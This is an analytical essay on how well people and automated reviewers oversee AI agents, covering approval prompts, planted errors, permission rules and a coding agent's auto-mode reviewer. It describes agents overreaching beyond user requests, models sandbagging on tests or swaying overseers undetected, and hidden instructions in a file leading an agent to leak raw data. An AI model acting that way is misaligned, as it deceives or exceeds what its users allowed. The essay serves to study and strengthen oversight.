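An auditor who draws a faulty payment may also fail to notice the fault. If the auditor notices it 13.6% of the time, the chance of finding it within 300 occurrences falls from 95% to 34%, and getting back to 95% would take about 2,200 occurrences. These figures assume an independent chance of noticing the fault each time, but an auditor who doesn't know that the unusual layout causes trouble might overlook every example.

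The calculation also depends on the sample being random, and people who check only what looks suspicious aren't sampling at random.

### Checking when the stakes are high

A second reply is that people save their attention for what matters. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous and a developer examines 20 actions, including 8 of the dangerous ones, the use rate is only 2%, but the developer has examined 80% of the dangerous actions. A low overall use rate therefore can't refute the third premise by itself.

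People describe their own checking as selective. Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they adjusted their effort to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the system. One said they would not use AI output directly in high-value work. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that they are selective too.

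Selective checking, like approval prompts, can fail because a person has to recognise the stakes before deciding to look. Another interviewee said of busy periods, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Selective checking works best when the danger is obvious without checking, such as when an agent is about to spend money.

### Whether the prospect of a check changes behaviour

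Checks can also prevent harm by deterring it, in which case counting the errors they catch understates their value. This is plausible for people. Suppose a contractor who sets up agents for clients can save money by skipping a safety setting. The prospect of an audit deters him if

chance of audit × chance of noticing × penalty > gain

If an auditor checks 1% of his work and has a 13.6% chance of noticing, the penalty has to be more than 735 times what he saves. If the auditor checks all of it, a penalty of about 7.4 times the saving is enough. So rare checks deter only if they are reliable or the penalties are severe.

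Deterrence doesn't prevent honest mistakes, such as Operator sending an email to the wrong person. If a model does respond to oversight, the prospect of a check could even teach it to behave well only when it expects one. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case raise a related worry about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A model that recognised a test for dangerous abilities could hide them, so a poor score would not prove that it lacked them.

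Overseers might still do better if they expect a test. Some participants in the coding experiment said they checked more carefully in the second round because they suspected a trap. But Anthropic's testers also knew they were being evaluated, and they were still not dependable.

### More than one reviewer

The last reply is that no single check has to be good if there are several. If two people each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands and their misses are independent, together they catch

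1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 25%

At that rate it would take 16 independent reviewers to catch 90%.

Reviewers who know about each other may not be independent. If the second reviewer looks half as hard, assuming that the first has done the work, the pair catches 19.5%. If both look half as hard because each relies on the other, they catch 13.1%, slightly less than one careful reviewer would alone. The AI Act's rule for biometric identification guards against this by requiring two people to verify a match separately, but even people who never speak will tend to miss the same difficult cases.

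Anthropic's experiment provides a rare measure of this overlap. Its automated reviewer missed 116 of the dangerous commands. If the testers' judgement had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have refused about 16 of those, but they refused only six. The commands the software missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

OpenAI also described Operator's safeguards as layered, with refusals of the riskiest tasks and a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email. In watch mode, Operator pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. Watch mode is stronger than a prompt because it requires the user to stay active on the page. But someone can keep a page open and move the mouse without following what the agent does.

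Layers can also become less independent over time. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case point out that AI systems may help write the monitors, tests and logging software that people use to oversee later systems. One undetected fault could then weaken several layers at once.

### Checks that look in the wrong place

Even a person who checks every time may not find the error. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, participants did more than the required check on nearly every task with a silent defect, but repaired only 28 of the 71 defects (39%).

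For example, in one task the agent wrote a function to add up a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. A participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund, and notice that the total was not zero. So running a test helped only those who already suspected that refunds might go wrong. In another task, the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes, and only one person in 12 caught it.

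Each participant also met code with visible failures, where the supplied checks failed and a comment exposed the problem. Participants recognised these readily. Dissanayake and colleagues publish no comparable repair rate for them, and participants had to get the checks to pass before handing in the task. For silent defects, the rate depended on the circumstances:

| Circumstance | Silent defects repaired |
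|---|---|
| First round | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Second round, after seeing first-round results | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Refunds task | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Back-to-back classes task | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Beginners in Python (6 people) | 17% |
| Intermediate (23 people) | 39% |
| Advanced (7 people) | 57% |
| Straight after a visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After a visible failure, then a correct task | 1 of 11 (9%) |

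Skill in Python helped, but experience with AI agents didn't. Even the advanced programmers missed more than two in five defects. Participants also could not tell when they were doing badly. Their average confidence was 4.50 out of 5 on the refunds task and 4.08 on the task with back-to-back classes, a small difference compared with the gap between 75% and 8%. An organisation would therefore learn very little from asking its overseers how sure they were.

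Time spent on a task was a better sign of whether participants had recognised the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they recognised it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. But part of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect, so requiring everyone to spend 11 minutes would not necessarily help them recognise more defects.

The last two rows of the table suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful and that one correct answer undoes this. If so, a highly accurate agent would leave its overseers careless most of the time. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, since the 9% comes from only six people. Another reason for doubt is that people who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure repaired about 39%. If people were careless except just after a failure, this group should have done about as badly as the six.

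These participants were users, mostly of intermediate skill, working on short exercises. Two thirds of the agent's first attempts were defective in some way, so the participants had much more reason to be suspicious than people who oversee a good agent at work. The code was also unfamiliar to them, whereas a professional who reviews her own team's software might know at once to test refunds.

### Supervising an agent on a manipulative website

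Overseeing an agent is even harder when the page is designed to mislead. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates the user. One site had a pre-ticked box agreeing to share the user's data, and another claimed a product was about to sell out. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised eight by watching recordings of Operator. They could pause a recording, approve the agent's action by letting the recording continue, or reject the action by skipping the task.

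Supervision appeared to help. Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. Tang and colleagues write that people did better with the agent in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show improvement in ten, a decline in two and no change in the other four, where everyone avoided the manipulation both alone and when supervising.

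Much of the credit belongs to the agent. In an earlier phase of the study, without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If the same happened in the recordings, those five cases are the best test of what the human contributed.

| Manipulation | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
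| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded choice | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration made to look compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Other 11 designs (average) | 90% | 98% |

On these five, supervisors avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. That is an improvement, but nearly half of the manipulations still succeeded when the decision fell to the person. Each percentage for a single design is based on only 10 to 12 people, so the fall from 40% to 25% is a difference of about one person.

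Supervisors also noticed less: they reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which people follow the agent's path and overlook the rest of the page. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones", one participant said. Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

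People who noticed less avoided more partly because of the agent's own contribution. Tang and colleagues also found that supervisors often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so stopped the harm without finding its cause. A cautious overseer can therefore sometimes prevent harm even when the fourth premise, that checking reveals the error, fails. But this caution also stops some harmless tasks, which the avoidance rates don't count. And participants lost nothing by skipping a task, because the purchases and personal details were fictional.

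Operator is now an old system, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is much less likely than its predecessor to take destructive or unauthorised actions while browsing. Better agents make fewer mistakes, but they don't make people any better at catching the ones that remain. An AI system may also influence the person overseeing it. According to the review of DeepMind's safety case, DeepMind found in its own tests that current models could sway people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

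### Stopping the harm in time

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital began using faulty software. Within 45 minutes, the software had sent more than four million orders to the market, and the firm lost more than $460 million. At that average rate of about $10 million a minute, the firm would still have lost about $50 million if a supervisor had stopped the software after five minutes. The software was not an AI system, but an AI agent with access to the same market could act just as fast.

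How much protection a given catch rate provides therefore depends on how fast the harm happens. An overseer who notices every wrong payment within a day gives good protection if the bank can reverse payments for a week, but almost none if payments become irreversible after an hour. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of the deployed systems they studied run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. This limits the damage from errors that build up gradually, but even the first step could be irreversible.

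*The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the AI Act requires a way to halt high-risk systems but doesn't specify who may order the halt, on what evidence, or what follows if the halt comes too late or was a mistake. A night-shift operator who has to call a manager before stopping a profitable system may spend longer on the call than on noticing the fault. *The Law of Stop* argues that it is sometimes safer for a machine to stop itself first and then call a person.

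### What a safety case would have to report

A developer who relies on overseers in a safety case should report how well they perform. The two most important figures are how often overseers use their tools when something is wrong and what share of serious errors they catch. Both should be measured under working conditions, with the normal workload, errors about as rare as they are in practice, and overseers who don't know which items are tests. The developer should also report how many harmless actions the overseers stop.

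Such evidence is scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* observes that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. But collecting such evidence would be feasible. If a company plants 59 realistic errors and its overseers catch all of them, it can be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of errors of that kind. With one planted error in every 200 items, the test needs 11,800 items. Ten reviewers who each handle 100 items a day would finish in 12 working days.

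A safety case should report catch rates separately for each kind of error and for the start and end of a session, because the rates can vary widely between them. It should also report them separately for each kind of overseer, since results from trained security staff would be weak evidence of how well customers using the same agent at home catch errors.

Of the developers discussed here, Anthropic has come closest to meeting this standard with its experiment, although the testers were not working on real projects. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers use), and the experiment doesn't show how well people do that.

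The safety case also has to describe the arrangements behind the figures. The reviewers of DeepMind's case ask developers for enough detail about review, approval and emergency stops to judge whether they would work under pressure, and for evidence that these controls were in place. They also ask for sample logs, examples of near misses, and an account of which changes would invalidate the case. A new default that lets agents act without approval would be one such change.

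The case should also include the amount of human work required. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%. A company that budgeted for the smaller figure but bought the other system would leave about a quarter of the necessary reviews undone.

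With these figures, a developer could work out how much safety has to come from sources other than human oversight. Suppose it decides to tolerate one serious mistake in 1,000 tasks. An agent like the early Operator, which made about five in 100, would meet that target only if overseers caught 98% of those mistakes. If a proper test showed that they caught 15%, the agent could make no more than one serious mistake in about 850 tasks.

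## Designs that make checking happen by default

If overseers catch too few of an agent's mistakes, a developer can make the agent more reliable or try to raise the catch rate. Some designs show overseers the evidence without making them open it. Others make people think before they accept an answer, or save their attention for the few actions that matter. Software can also run checks itself, without waiting for a person to start them.

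### Showing what an action would do

Quoting the supporting passage beside a claim saves readers most of the work of opening a source. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, nearly everyone opened evidence that was one click away. It is harder to show the relevant evidence beside an agent's request, because the reason to refuse it may lie several steps earlier in the agent's work.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so a careful person could read the whole permission request and find nothing wrong.

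The researchers designed a prompt that shows the user's original instruction, the exact file and recipient, and a one- or two-sentence summary of the combined effect: the file comes from raw invoice rows, and this action would send it to the auditor. The facts come from a separate program that records what the agent does, not from the agent's own account. The person still has to judge whether the action breaks the instruction, because the prompt doesn't include that judgment.

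Eighty unpaid volunteers each answered 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
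| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect cut unsafe approvals by a further eight points, but after statistical adjustment the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 20 points to a rise of four. It didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several files, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the last two versions.

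The best version took twice as long as the short description. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 28 more minutes on them and might soon start skimming. Twelve requests are too few to show whether that would happen, and because half were unsafe, the volunteers had good reason to stay alert.

A summary can also be wrong. In a separate test, the program behind the prompt detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a violation it misses never appears on the screen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to produce harmless-looking summaries for human reviewers. A reassuring summary is risky even without an attacker. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that their clearer display raised people's confidence but not their catch rate.

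### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts quick acceptance, for example by hiding the AI system's answer until the person has recorded their own. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such designs reduced overreliance on AI advice significantly more than simple explanations did. But people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. The designs also most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may already be the least likely to accept a suggestion uncritically.

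*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Dong Yan, 2026) supports the idea with an experiment on trainee teachers in China. The trainees received classroom scenarios, each with four possible teaching plans and four possible reasons. In one scenario, a student rarely speaks up in class but takes notes and finishes the work. The misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement and recommended calling on students at random. An answer counted as correct only if both the plan and the reason matched those chosen by a panel of experts.

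| | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Correct when the advice was sound | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Copied misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |

Judging first raised accuracy by 16.2 points when the advice was misleading and lowered it by one point when the advice was sound. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy if more than about 6% of the advice is misleading (1.0 ÷ (1.0 + 16.2)). But the one-point loss is uncertain, and its confidence interval extends to a loss of about 12 points, which would raise the threshold to about 43%. Half of the advice in the experiment was misleading, so judging first improved overall accuracy there, but it might not with a system that is usually right.

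Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested a more accurate system in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Its advice was right 92.5% of the time. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, as in a passport check. In one experiment, 86 people made their own decision first and saw the system's verdict only if it disagreed. They were right 93.2% of the time, not significantly better than when the verdict was on the screen from the start.

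This design can't catch errors that the person and the system share. When the system was wrong, people's first answers matched its mistake about a quarter of the time, so no warning appeared. Compared with people who saw every verdict from the start, they were better at resisting the wrong verdicts they saw, but they ended up agreeing with the system's mistakes more often (2.8% of all decisions, compared with 2.1%). In another of the experiments, people could press a key to see the advice. They did so in 26.5% of trials and performed no better overall.

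*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. Having people judge before they see the AI's advice seems most worthwhile when they can do the task fairly well alone and the advice is often wrong. Someone overseeing a good AI agent is in nearly the opposite position, and can't realistically write their own version of a program before reading the agent's.

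### Asking about plans and risks

Another approach is to ask people fewer questions, with each covering more of the work. A developer who reviews a plan can judge dozens of intended actions at once, in ordinary language. The high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people read them. Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar approach for finished work, in which the agent completes one logical unit and then shows all the changes together. This check can come too late if one of the changes was irreversible.

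People may still accept a plausible plan that contains a mistake. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to answer questions about what the plan assumed, a second about what would happen if a step changed, and a third both kinds. A fourth group answered no questions.

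People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the paper concludes that these questions reduced overreliance most effectively. But the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the what-if questions, not with having no questions. A further analysis that adjusted for differences between people reverses the ranking, putting the assumption questions last. It also reverses the order of easy and hard tasks, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards. The evidence is too weak to justify adding questions to every plan. Participants also rated the what-if questions as more helpful than the assumption questions, so a company that asked its users to choose would probably end up with the what-if questions, even though people who answered them accepted more faulty drafts.

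A system can rank individual actions by risk and ask only about the riskiest, instead of grouping actions into plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* notes that Microsoft has argued for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, two of them dangerous, and a developer will examine only 20. The developer would see 0.4 dangerous requests on average by picking 20 at random, but would see both if a risk ranking put them in the top 20.

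But if the ranking puts a dangerous action in 21st place, the developer never sees it. However careful people are, they can catch only the dangerous actions that the system escalates. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 products in April 2026 and found none that adjusted its prompts to risk in this way, although many show prompts only for certain types of action.

Software could also learn how a particular person would answer and ask only when it is unsure. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data they would let an agent share in imagined situations, such as booking a flight. Their model predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly, and 94.4% of those it was most confident about. With no record of a person's earlier choices, its accuracy was 66.9%, but a few past decisions improved it considerably.

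A model that predicts people's answers to permission requests would save them a lot of clicking, but the answers it predicts may not be good ones. If it is trained on someone who approves everything, it will learn to approve everything. The researchers found that participants often struggled to set permissions well, granting too much or too little.

### Permission rules that users write

If people make poor decisions when interrupted, letting them set rules calmly in advance seems sensible. Ting Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 American adults who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and spending. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond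 them.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model had already reviewed the actions and passed ten to the user. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
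|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching requests approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After correction for multiple comparisons, they were significantly worse than approving every action, but not significantly worse than automated review. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later. Even for private information, where every request in the simulation was overreach, only 10 of 35 people chose "never".

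That explains why the rules blocked few actions automatically, but not why people with rules approved more of the requests that reached them. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they no longer needed to be as careful. The three groups are not quite comparable on this measure, because the third group saw only requests covered by an "ask" rule. But this can't explain the whole difference, since 60% of all overreaching actions still went ahead in that group.

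Some of the overreach was also hardly harmful. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many people might be glad if it did. Without that action, the approval rates fall to 32% for those who approved every action, 40% with the model's review, and 61% with rules, but the gap doesn't shrink. There are more serious doubts because the day was simulated, nobody's money or data was at risk, and four broad categories gave people little chance to write precise rules. A rule that allowed payments under $20 to a known taxi firm might work much better.

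The people who wrote rules did not report feeling less in control than the others, so a company that asked its customers how in control they felt would not learn that the rules were protecting them less.

### Time to undo a mistake

An overseer who notices an error can act on it only if there is still time. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. If the user did nothing, the agent would carry on, so the user wouldn't have to answer a prompt each time. Nobody in the study tried this design.

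In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without approval, because the developer can inspect and reverse the edits later through version control (software that records every change to the files). This removes many approval requests at little risk, provided that someone inspects the edits before the code goes live.

An interface could also label each action as reversible or not, so that a busy person knows which actions to check. The label would have to reflect the action's consequences, not only the type of command. Deleting a branch of code on a developer's own computer is usually easy to undo if a copy exists on the shared server, but deleting the server's copy may destroy a colleague's work. Some actions are reversible only in a narrow technical sense. An agent can delete a public post a minute after publishing it, but people may already have read it.

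### Planting errors in live work

Airports plant false threats to keep baggage screeners alert. Software adds a stored image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and tells the screener that the threat was false once they detect it. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, many countries require this system, known as threat image projection. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

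Planted threats may improve detection as well as measure it. In the first of the paper's experiments, 102 students searched displays of Ls for a T, which appeared in 10% of them. The researchers added 50 displays to the usual 250 and told the students after each extra one whether it had contained a T. Some students got the extra displays in one block, and others got them scattered through the task. Both groups caught more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with almost no extra false alarms. They also took longer to decide that a display contained no T (2.99 seconds on average, compared with 2.76).

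A later experiment suggests that the feedback was not essential. Planted targets seem to work by making targets feel more common. The benefit was largest for the kind of target the researchers planted most often, because people looked for its features. If this holds for AI oversight, a company that plants only commands to delete databases may make its overseers better at spotting deletions but not at noticing an agent that copies a password.

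Planted errors must also be realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) point out in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that threat images sometimes contain visual flaws or appear in implausible places, which could make them less effective. A planted dangerous command unrelated to the agent's task would have the same weakness.

Planting errors adds work. Suppose overseers review 1,000 actions, five of them faulty. To raise the share of faulty actions to 10%, a company would have to plant about 106 faulty ones, which would give overseers about 11% more to review. The company would also need a reliable way to remove the planted errors that overseers miss. For example, a false citation planted in a legal brief must not reach the court.

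Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors in agents' output and treating misses as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge staff performance. If reviewers' pay depends on finding planted errors, they may earn more by learning to recognise those than by finding real ones. The benefits measured so far come from searches for letters and weapons, not from people reviewing AI agents.

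### Breaks, rotation and second readers

Organisations can also change the conditions under which people check. Mitchell and colleagues list enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that spread long-running oversight over several people. They suggest that people should regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they keep the skill they need to judge the AI's work. They also want the overseer to be someone who doesn't benefit when the AI system's output is approved. For example, a developer who is eager to finish a task is a poor choice to approve an agent's shortcut.

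These are sensible proposals, but Mitchell and colleagues have not measured their effects on the oversight of AI agents. Research on visual search gives some reason for caution. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and making them wait before answering did not prevent this, nor did filming them or using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. So giving a reviewer five protected minutes for each case may be necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that they will spend the time looking for errors.

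In some search experiments, having a second person examine each display reduced the extra misses that occur when targets are rare, but in others it didn't. A second reader roughly doubles the labour, so few organisations could afford one for every action a busy agent takes, but many could afford one for the few actions that are irreversible.

### Checks that nobody has to start

Software can find some errors without human judgement. A program could look up every case cited in a legal brief and flag those that don't exist before the lawyer sees the draft. It would catch invented cases even if the lawyer never clicked a link, but it would miss real cases that don't support the argument. Checking whether a passage supports a claim takes interpretation, so a program that does this can make mistakes.

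The same is true of an agent's actions. A fixed rule can stop a command that deletes the home directory, but deciding whether "clean up old branches" was meant to include the shared ones takes judgement. Anthropic has described how Claude Code's auto mode uses AI models to make such judgements.

In auto mode, the agent can edit files inside the project folder and take actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, without review. An automated reviewer judges most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services. Auto mode still applies the developer's narrow allow rules, but it ignores those broad enough to let the agent run any code. Otherwise, the rules that many developers wrote to avoid prompts would also let the most dangerous commands skip review.

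The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it that a bad action is fine, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which may contain an attacker's instructions. A separate check scans those pages and files for such instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. Control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so most blocks don't interrupt anyone.

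This design directly addresses the main weakness in oversight, which is that people often don't check. The check runs on every action that reaches the reviewer, regardless of the volume or the hour. How much safety it adds depends on the reviewer's errors.

### What the automated reviewer gets wrong

The reviewer makes a quick pass that flags anything that might be dangerous, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates from three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its own staff, 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

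| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes most of the false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. At an 8.5% false alarm rate, an agent doing harmless work would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 actions, and the user would have to answer prompts again. At 0.4%, it would reach the limit after about 5,000 actions. Anthropic accepted more missed overreach to keep interruptions rare, and developers make a similar tradeoff when they write a broad allow rule.

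The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer may also find harder to spot.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Wang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model can't resolve some of these cases, because the user never stated the information it would need. But the user could often settle the matter in seconds if asked a clear question.

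In later tests, Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, then strengthened the reviewer against those that succeeded. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and a second set that Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen set, the stronger reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses, the 7% is not an estimate of how often the reviewer fails in ordinary use.

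In another commissioned test, by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack recent Claude models succeeded with auto mode on. This is weak evidence of auto mode's effect, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without it. At that rate, one would expect fewer than one success in 720 attempts.

Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of those under auto mode and 6.3% of those under manual approval. The gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested, but the same shares could arise even if the two modes were equally safe.

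Suppose manual mode and auto mode each have 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 63. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of those contain serious harm. If they flag 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because agents left alone produce more minor oddities, only 2.4% do. Anthropic could rule this out by publishing the number of sessions in each mode and the number it flagged.

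The experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoids this problem. The automated reviewer did much better than people clicking through prompts, but those people caught very little. Anthropic itself says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

### Who checks the reviewer

Automated review can strengthen human oversight or replace it, depending on what the person was doing before. It adds a check for developers who used to start sessions with all prompts bypassed. For developers who read every command, it replaces a human check with an automated one. Many developers fall between these groups because they approved nearly everything, and the human check they give up may have involved little actual review.

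Combining model review with user approval doesn't always keep the strengths of both. In Yan's experiment, a model reviewed actions first and escalated all seven overreaching ones to the user, but people then approved 46% of them. Blocking every escalated action would have prevented all seven. However, the model also escalated three necessary actions, so blocking them would have left part of the work undone. It would also have stopped things that some users wanted, such as the call to the airport.

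Hossain and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When their monitoring program blocked actions automatically, it reduced the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little disruption to harmless work. Volunteers who saw a correct statement of the consequences still approved 24.2% of unsafe requests. These were different tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that asking a person is most useful when the person has information that the software lacks, such as what "clean up" was meant to include. If the software can already detect that an action breaks an explicit instruction, asking for approval mainly gives the person a chance to allow it.

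Automated review can also make it harder for a person to step in when needed. A developer who gets control back after three blocks in a row may not have looked at the session for an hour, and has to work out what the agent was attempting and why it kept failing. This is another example of Bainbridge's irony of automation, and it is worse here because the cases that reach the person are the difficult ones.

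Wang and colleagues argue that using one language model to guard another is circular, because an attack that fools the agent may also fool the reviewer. Auto mode hides web pages and files from the reviewer, which blocks the most obvious way to attack it but doesn't remove any weaknesses the two models share. In March 2026 the reviewer was also a Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, so it may have misread some situations in the same way as the agent.

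Wang and colleagues also argue from industry practice. In April 2026, they wrote that none of the 21 products they surveyed relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That is hard to reconcile with auto mode, which Anthropic had described the month before, and the argument is much weaker now that auto mode is the default for most Claude Code users. But what companies choose to deploy was never good evidence of what is safe, so the adoption of auto mode doesn't show that it is safe either.

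Someone still has to measure how often the reviewer fails. Reading a random sample of the actions it allows would be slow. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer misses 17% of those, only about one allowed action in 5,900 is dangerous. A person who read 1,000 allowed actions would have a 16% chance of seeing at least one dangerous action, and might not recognise it.

Planting dangerous actions is much more efficient. With 500 realistic ones, a company could measure a miss rate of 17% to within about three percentage points. A small team could do this as its main job and have time to examine each failure. That would be a better use of human attention than asking every developer to judge hundreds of commands a day. But the team would be overseeing the reviewer rather than individual users' sessions, so it wouldn't help a user at the time the agent deletes their files.

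Outside testers are useful because a company that sells the agent benefits from a low miss rate. Apollo's test is a good example to follow, since Anthropic hadn't seen the attacks and couldn't adjust the reviewer to catch them. But that pilot lasted only two weeks, and a change to the agent, the reviewer or the attackers' methods can make an old miss rate out of date. Someone would have to repeat the test with new attacks after every major update.
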